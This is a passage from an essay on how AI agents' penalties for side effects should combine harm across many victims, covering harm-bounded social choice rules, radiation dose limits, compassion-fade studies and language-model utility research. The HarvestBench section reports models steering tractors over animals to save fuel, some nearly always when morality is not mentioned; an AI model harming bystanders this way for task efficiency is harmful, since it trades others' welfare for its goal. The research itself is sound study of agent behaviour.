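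*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out a rule of this type for AI models that serve people with conflicting preferences. It describes each person's preferences by a list of numbers, one for each feature of a possible response, and describes a model by the average amount of each feature its choices deliver. Multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the results gives the person's welfare, measured against a model that chooses at random.

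Their *harm-bounded* rule considers only models that keep every person's welfare at or above a floor, and chooses the one with the highest weighted total welfare. The weights add up to 1, so the total is strictly a weighted average, but summing and averaging give the same choice here because the list of people is fixed and there is no separate task reward. The rule therefore combines an individual limit with a sum.

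Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the rule's choice also maximises a weighted total without floors, if the people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. An individual floor thus works like a higher caring coefficient for certain people, as in the version of *Be Considerate* with one coefficient per person. The designer doesn't need to know in advance who needs the extra weight, because the calculation determines this.

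The floor can take several forms. A floor of zero means that nobody is worse off than with a random model. Another version limits each person's loss to a given share of the most they could have gained. A third applies the worst-off rule and breaks ties with a sum. It sets everyone's floor at the highest level that the worst-off person can reach, then uses the weighted total to choose among the models that achieve it.

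Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rule to 2,387 people's preferences over language model responses. Without a floor, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than a random model would have, as did the usual method of training on pooled human feedback. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose floors affected the result. The researchers calculated these results from preferences they had estimated, so the results show what the rule would choose, not how people would fare with a deployed model.

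A strict floor can give one person a veto. Suppose 999 people have identical preferences and one person has the opposite preferences. The dissenter loses whatever the 999 gain, so a floor of zero forces everyone's welfare to zero. If the floor instead lets the dissenter lose up to a tenth of their possible gain, the others can have a tenth of theirs.

### Radiation limits as a precedent

Radiation protection has long combined limits for individuals with a sum over everyone. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice underlies virtually all international standards and national regulations in the field. Its current general recommendations are ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), also known as Publication 103. They rest on three principles, which the commission first set out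 in 1977:

- *Justification* requires that any decision that changes people's exposure does more good than harm.
- *Optimisation* means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as is reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors.
- *Dose limits* cap the total dose that any one person may receive from regulated sources in planned situations. They don't apply to the medical exposure of patients.

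Optimisation is the part that considers how many people are exposed and weighs this against cost. It can use the *collective dose*, which is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. Planners must also observe a *dose constraint*, which limits the dose a single source may deliver to an individual. ICRP says they should reject any option above this limit at the planning stage. As in the crate example, unacceptable options are removed before the trade-off begins.

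The commission also restricts the use of the sum. Suppose a billion people each receive a dose of one millionth of a sievert, for a collective dose of 1,000 sieverts. At about 5% per sievert, ICRP's figure for the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects, this would suggest 50 cases, although each person's risk is only one in 20 million. Publication 103 advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses and calls it inappropriate to add up very low doses over long periods. It recommends the collective dose mainly for comparing technologies and procedures, especially where workers are exposed. Before these 2007 recommendations, some members of an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee had described sums of very small doses over extremely large populations as "somewhat problematic".

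This advice doesn't follow from ICRP's model of the risk. The commission assumes that even a small dose raises the risk in proportion to its size, and it gives this as the basis for adding doses together. If the assumption were right, the correct expected number of cases would be 50. If doses this small were harmless, it would be zero, and nobody can settle which is right by observing people whose individual risk is so small.

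An AI agent that sums estimated harms faces the same difficulty. If it overestimates each person's loss by 0.001, the total error for a million people is 1,000. If its errors are instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, they largely cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of only 1. Even a designer who accepts aggregation therefore has a practical reason to distrust sums of tiny harms. This is a reason to improve the estimates or limit how the agent uses them, not to divide by the number of people.

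The comparison with radiation is limited because sieverts provide a common scale for doses, and designers of side-effect penalties have no such scale for most harms. The radiation protection system may also change, since ICRP plans to issue new general recommendations around 2030. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* describes the present system as robust but in need of adapting to changes in science and society.

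Two features of the system could carry over directly. Patients are exempt from the dose limits because they benefit from the exposure, and a designer could likewise let a user accept a larger loss than the agent may impose on a bystander. The dose limit also covers a person's total from all regulated sources, while the constraint for a single source is lower. This matters where many agents each do a little harm to the same people. In the earlier example with 100,000 agents, every agent would stay far below a per-agent limit of 10, yet each bystander would lose 100. To keep each bystander's total at 10, the limit per agent would have to be 0.0001, and whoever set that limit would have to know how many agents there are.

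## How people and language models respond to the number of victims

Instead of writing a penalty by hand, designers can train a program to predict how bad people would judge an outcome to be, or ask a language model to judge it, and use the result as the penalty. Nobody then chooses between a sum and an average, so the penalty grows with the number of victims in whatever way the judgements do, even if the people who gave them would not defend that pattern on reflection.

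### What people give

Psychologists call it *compassion fade* when people respond less strongly as the number of people in need rises. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked students at a Swedish university how much they would give to poor children identified by name and photograph. In the first three experiments, students could give up to 70 Swedish crowns. The table shows the average gift to the whole group of children.

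| Experiment | Students | Money | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 208 | hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | not tested |
| 1b | 168 | real | 24.5 | 21.5 | not tested |
| 2 | 107 | real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 3, unrelated children | 131 in all | hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| 3, children as a family | (same 131) | hypothetical | not tested | 32.9 | 32.1 |

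A student who added up the children's needs would have no reason to give less to a larger group, since a crown can do as much good among eight children as it can for one. Averaging the needs would have kept gifts level, but gifts to unrelated children fell, so they were discounted for group size slightly more than averaging would imply. If we treat the gift as a penalty for widespread harm and divide by n^p, as in the previous section, the fall from 24.9 to 21.3 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.08, and the fall from 31.8 to 20.0 to about 1.22.

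The effect was smaller when students gave real money. Adding a second child lowered the hypothetical gift by 30% in experiment 1a but the real gift by only 12% in experiment 1b, and that difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Experiment 2 gives stronger evidence because every student made choices about one, two and eight children, and one of those choices, picked at random, determined what they actually gave. Gifts fell steadily as the number of children rose, and the decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 14% between one child and eight.

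Västfjäll and colleagues attributed the decline to feelings. In experiment 2, they measured activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile, and it was highest when students saw a single child. Students also rated a gift to two children as slightly less likely to make a real difference than a gift to one, but this didn't explain the smaller gifts.

The decline disappeared when the researchers put the same children in one photograph and called them a family. Eight siblings received about as much as one child. A penalty learned from such responses would depend on whether a description presented the victims as one group or as separate people, which is the same problem that arises with households and head counts.

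In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known related experiment, which tested whether people give more to a named victim than to a statistic. They found no such effect among about 1,000 participants. The experiment compared kinds of description rather than numbers of victims, so the result doesn't refute compassion fade. But it is safer to conclude that donations don't grow with the number of children than that they shrink.

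Dilution also has a human counterpart. *Investigating the Effect of Compassion Fade in Volunteer Tourism* summarises earlier findings that people become less willing to help as the total number of victims rises, even if the number they can save stays the same. In an example from Västfjäll and colleagues, you can save one woman's life with a donation, and then learn that 87 other people are also at risk. You would probably give less, even though your donation would help her just as much. The comparison with dilution isn't exact, because the 87 are in danger themselves.

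### Deaths, crimes and whole populations

A side-effect penalty concerns causing harm rather than failing to help, and the fourth experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues comes closer to that case. They asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to imagine a derailed train leaking poison and to choose between two emergency plans. Under plan A, either 60 or 40 people would die, with equal probability, for an expected 50 deaths. Under plan B, either 150 people or none would die, for an expected 75. About half the students chose plan B, and many said they liked the chance that nobody would die.

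Other students read versions in which one, two or three named engineers died even in plan B's better outcome. The share who chose plan B was 34% with one engineer, 33% with two and 40% with three, and the last increase could be chance. Adding the first death changed many choices, although it raised the expected number of deaths only from 75 to 75.5. Adding a second or third death didn't make students less willing to choose plan B. This resembles a penalty for harming anyone, regardless of how many. However, the first death also removed the chance of losing nobody, and no version had a single unnamed victim, so we can't tell how much naming the engineer mattered.

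*The Scope-Severity Paradox* (Nordgren and McDonnell, 2011) reports that participants judged a crime to be less severe, and recommended a lighter punishment, when it had more victims. The researchers found the same tendency in real jury verdicts, and suggested that people find it easier to picture a few victims than many. If all victims are harmed equally, adding more raises the sum of harm and leaves the average unchanged, so neither measure matches these judgements.

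People may not endorse such judgements after thinking about them. Caviola and colleagues tested this for whole populations in *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), using nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare, so neither the total view nor the average view fully describes their preferences. They even favoured adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average welfare, as in Parfit's example of a hell. When prompted to reflect, participants preferred the better total more strongly.

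That result somewhat supports summing, but it comes from judgements about which population is better. Nobody had to give anything up, so it doesn't settle how heavily an agent should weigh harm to bystanders against completing its task.

### From judgements to a penalty

How a designer collects judgements affects which of these patterns appear in the penalty. In most of the experiments above, each person saw only one number of victims, as happens when a designer asks people to rate one outcome at a time. If their ratings for harming children matched the hypothetical gifts to unrelated children, 31.8 for one child and 20.0 for eight, an agent with this penalty would harm eight children to avoid harming one.

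If people saw harm to eight bystanders and the same harm to one side by side, most would presumably rather spare the eight. A program trained on such comparisons could learn that order. But a sum, a square root and a logarithm all produce the same order, so the designer would also have to ask how much of the task people would give up to prevent each outcome to find out how much larger the penalty should be.

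Another approach is to write down a formula for human moral judgement and have the AI system use it. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, does this for a psychological theory in which people understand every wrong as one agent harming one vulnerable victim. When there are n victims, people merge them into a single group, and each victim's perceived vulnerability is the group's vulnerability divided by n. The perceived wrongness of an action is

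k(A × P × H)^α

where A is how intentional the action seems, P is how vulnerable the victim seems, and H is how strongly the action seems to cause the harm. The numbers k and α adjust the result to the type of act and the culture.

Varshney proposes division by n as the structure behind compassion fade but presents no new data. Whether the formula predicts a fade depends on which vulnerability we use. If we use the group's vulnerability, which stays constant, harming eight people is exactly as wrong as harming one. If we use the individual's and set α to 1, harming eight is only an eighth as wrong as harming one. The real gifts in experiment 2 fell by 14%, which the formula matches if α is about 0.075.

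An AI system that used the formula this way would have the same dilution. Varshney recommends describing the people a policy protects as a specific, vulnerable person. This might keep a reader's concern from fading, but a description of one victim leaves out the other 99. It would help with an averaged response, but it would not make the penalty grow with the number of people harmed.

### A logarithm in language models

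Language models may respond differently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from a terminal illness. They usually asked each question ten times, varying the order of the two options. They used the choices to estimate a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. They let the utility vary randomly around a mean because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

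For outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as N lives from one country, they then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for each kind of unit. This often fitted very well, and they left out the cases where it didn't. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The next life after N adds about a/N, so each further life counts for less, but the total never stops rising.

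This is between a sum and an average. For example, suppose the penalty for making n students walk an extra step is 1 + ln n, which is 1 for a single student. The robot chef would then put the salt back only if there were at least 55 students, compared with 6 under a sum and 26 with p = 0.5.

The 1 in that formula is an assumption. A logarithm is undefined at zero, so we can use the fitted curve to compare one victim with a hundred, but not one with none. A designer using the curve as a penalty would have to decide separately how much the first harm matters relative to completing the task.

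A logarithmic fit doesn't prove that a model places less value on each additional life. Suppose a model sums harm, valuing N lives at exactly N, but misjudges each number by a random percentage. It would confuse 1,000 with 2,000 as often as 10 with 20, and the same method would find a logarithmic utility.

Gambles could separate the two explanations. Suppose a model must choose between saving 100 people for certain and an equal chance of saving 1,000 or 1. A summing model would take the gamble, which saves 500.5 people on average. A model with logarithmic utility would save the 100, because the gamble's expected utility is about 3.5 (half of ln 1,000) and the utility of saving 100 is about 4.6 (ln 100). Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that more capable models came closer to valuing them at their expected utility. But they reported this for a general set of outcomes, not for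 these curves.

This method's best-known results are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the curves that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such ratios look dramatic because the curves are logarithmic. A ten-to-one ratio corresponds to a difference in utility only about 3.3 times that between saving one person and saving two from the same country.

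The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The options are worded as observations about the state of the world, and the model has to pick the world it would prefer without being told that the people in the other option will die. A model could therefore choose the more welcome of two pieces of news without deciding whom to save. Critics who spelled out the deaths as well as the rescues got ratios much closer to one. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, so its results are open to the same doubt.

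Forced choices can also hide indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick the first option, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick the second. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so these answers cancel out and count as indifference. This is a reasonable correction, but it can't show what a model would do if the choice required it to give something up.

### Making language models pay

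In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each controlled a pair of tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm for 30 shifts. When an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model could either drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go round it, which usually used 2 units. All nine models steered around nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

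Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score would depend partly on their morality, without mentioning animals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then drove over the animal in 0.4% of encounters, Claude Sonnet 5 in 18%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39% and GPT-4o mini in 99%. When the researchers removed the reference to morality, Terra drove over every animal. About 22% of detours were free, so Terra must have passed up free detours that an agent with even a tiny caring coefficient would have taken.

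The researchers also varied how much fuel a detour took. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when going round took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8. Terra spared slightly fewer animals as detours took more fuel, but still spared about 95% at 8 units. Four of the six models in this part of the study responded measurably to the amount of fuel required. For both Sonnet 5 and Terra, the break-even amount of fuel for sparing one animal was therefore above 8 units in most encounters. Using 8 units was a small sacrifice because no tractor ran out of fuel.

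Every choice concerned a single animal, so we can't tell from these results whether the models add harms up or average them. More careful models spent fuel to spare animals many times in a shift, because an animal they spared could block the route again. But each decision went to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the earlier ones, so the models couldn't add up the harm or the fuel across decisions.

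Two changes to the game would show how the models combine harms. The researchers could put several animals in the tractor's path and measure how much fuel a model would use to spare them all. They could also leave one animal in the path and tell the model about more animals elsewhere in the field. The table shows how the maximum amount of fuel a model would use should change under each rule, if it values all the animals equally.

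| Rule | More animals in the path, same number in the field | One animal in the path, more elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | rises in proportion | stays the same |
| Average over all animals in the field | rises in proportion | falls |
| Average over the animals in the path | stays the same | stays the same |
| Logarithm of the number in the path | rises by the same amount with each doubling | stays the same |

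The first change alone couldn't distinguish a sum from an average over the whole field. It would also be reasonable to look for compassion fade towards animals, since *Investigating the Effect of Compassion Fade in Volunteer Tourism* notes that people can show it.

The closest existing evidence is Claude's response to the number of unreviewed conversations in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. But that number measured a downside of stepping in, and Claude couldn't know whether anyone in those conversations would be harmed.

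Even a good test of how a language model responds to the number of victims might produce results that apply to only one set of instructions. When Brazilek and colleagues removed a section with four points about driving the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Gemini's rate stayed low when they replaced the section with irrelevant text of the same length, so the section's length hadn't caused the higher rate. A designer who uses a language model to supply the penalty would therefore have to test its response to numbers under the agent's exact instructions, and again whenever those instructions change.
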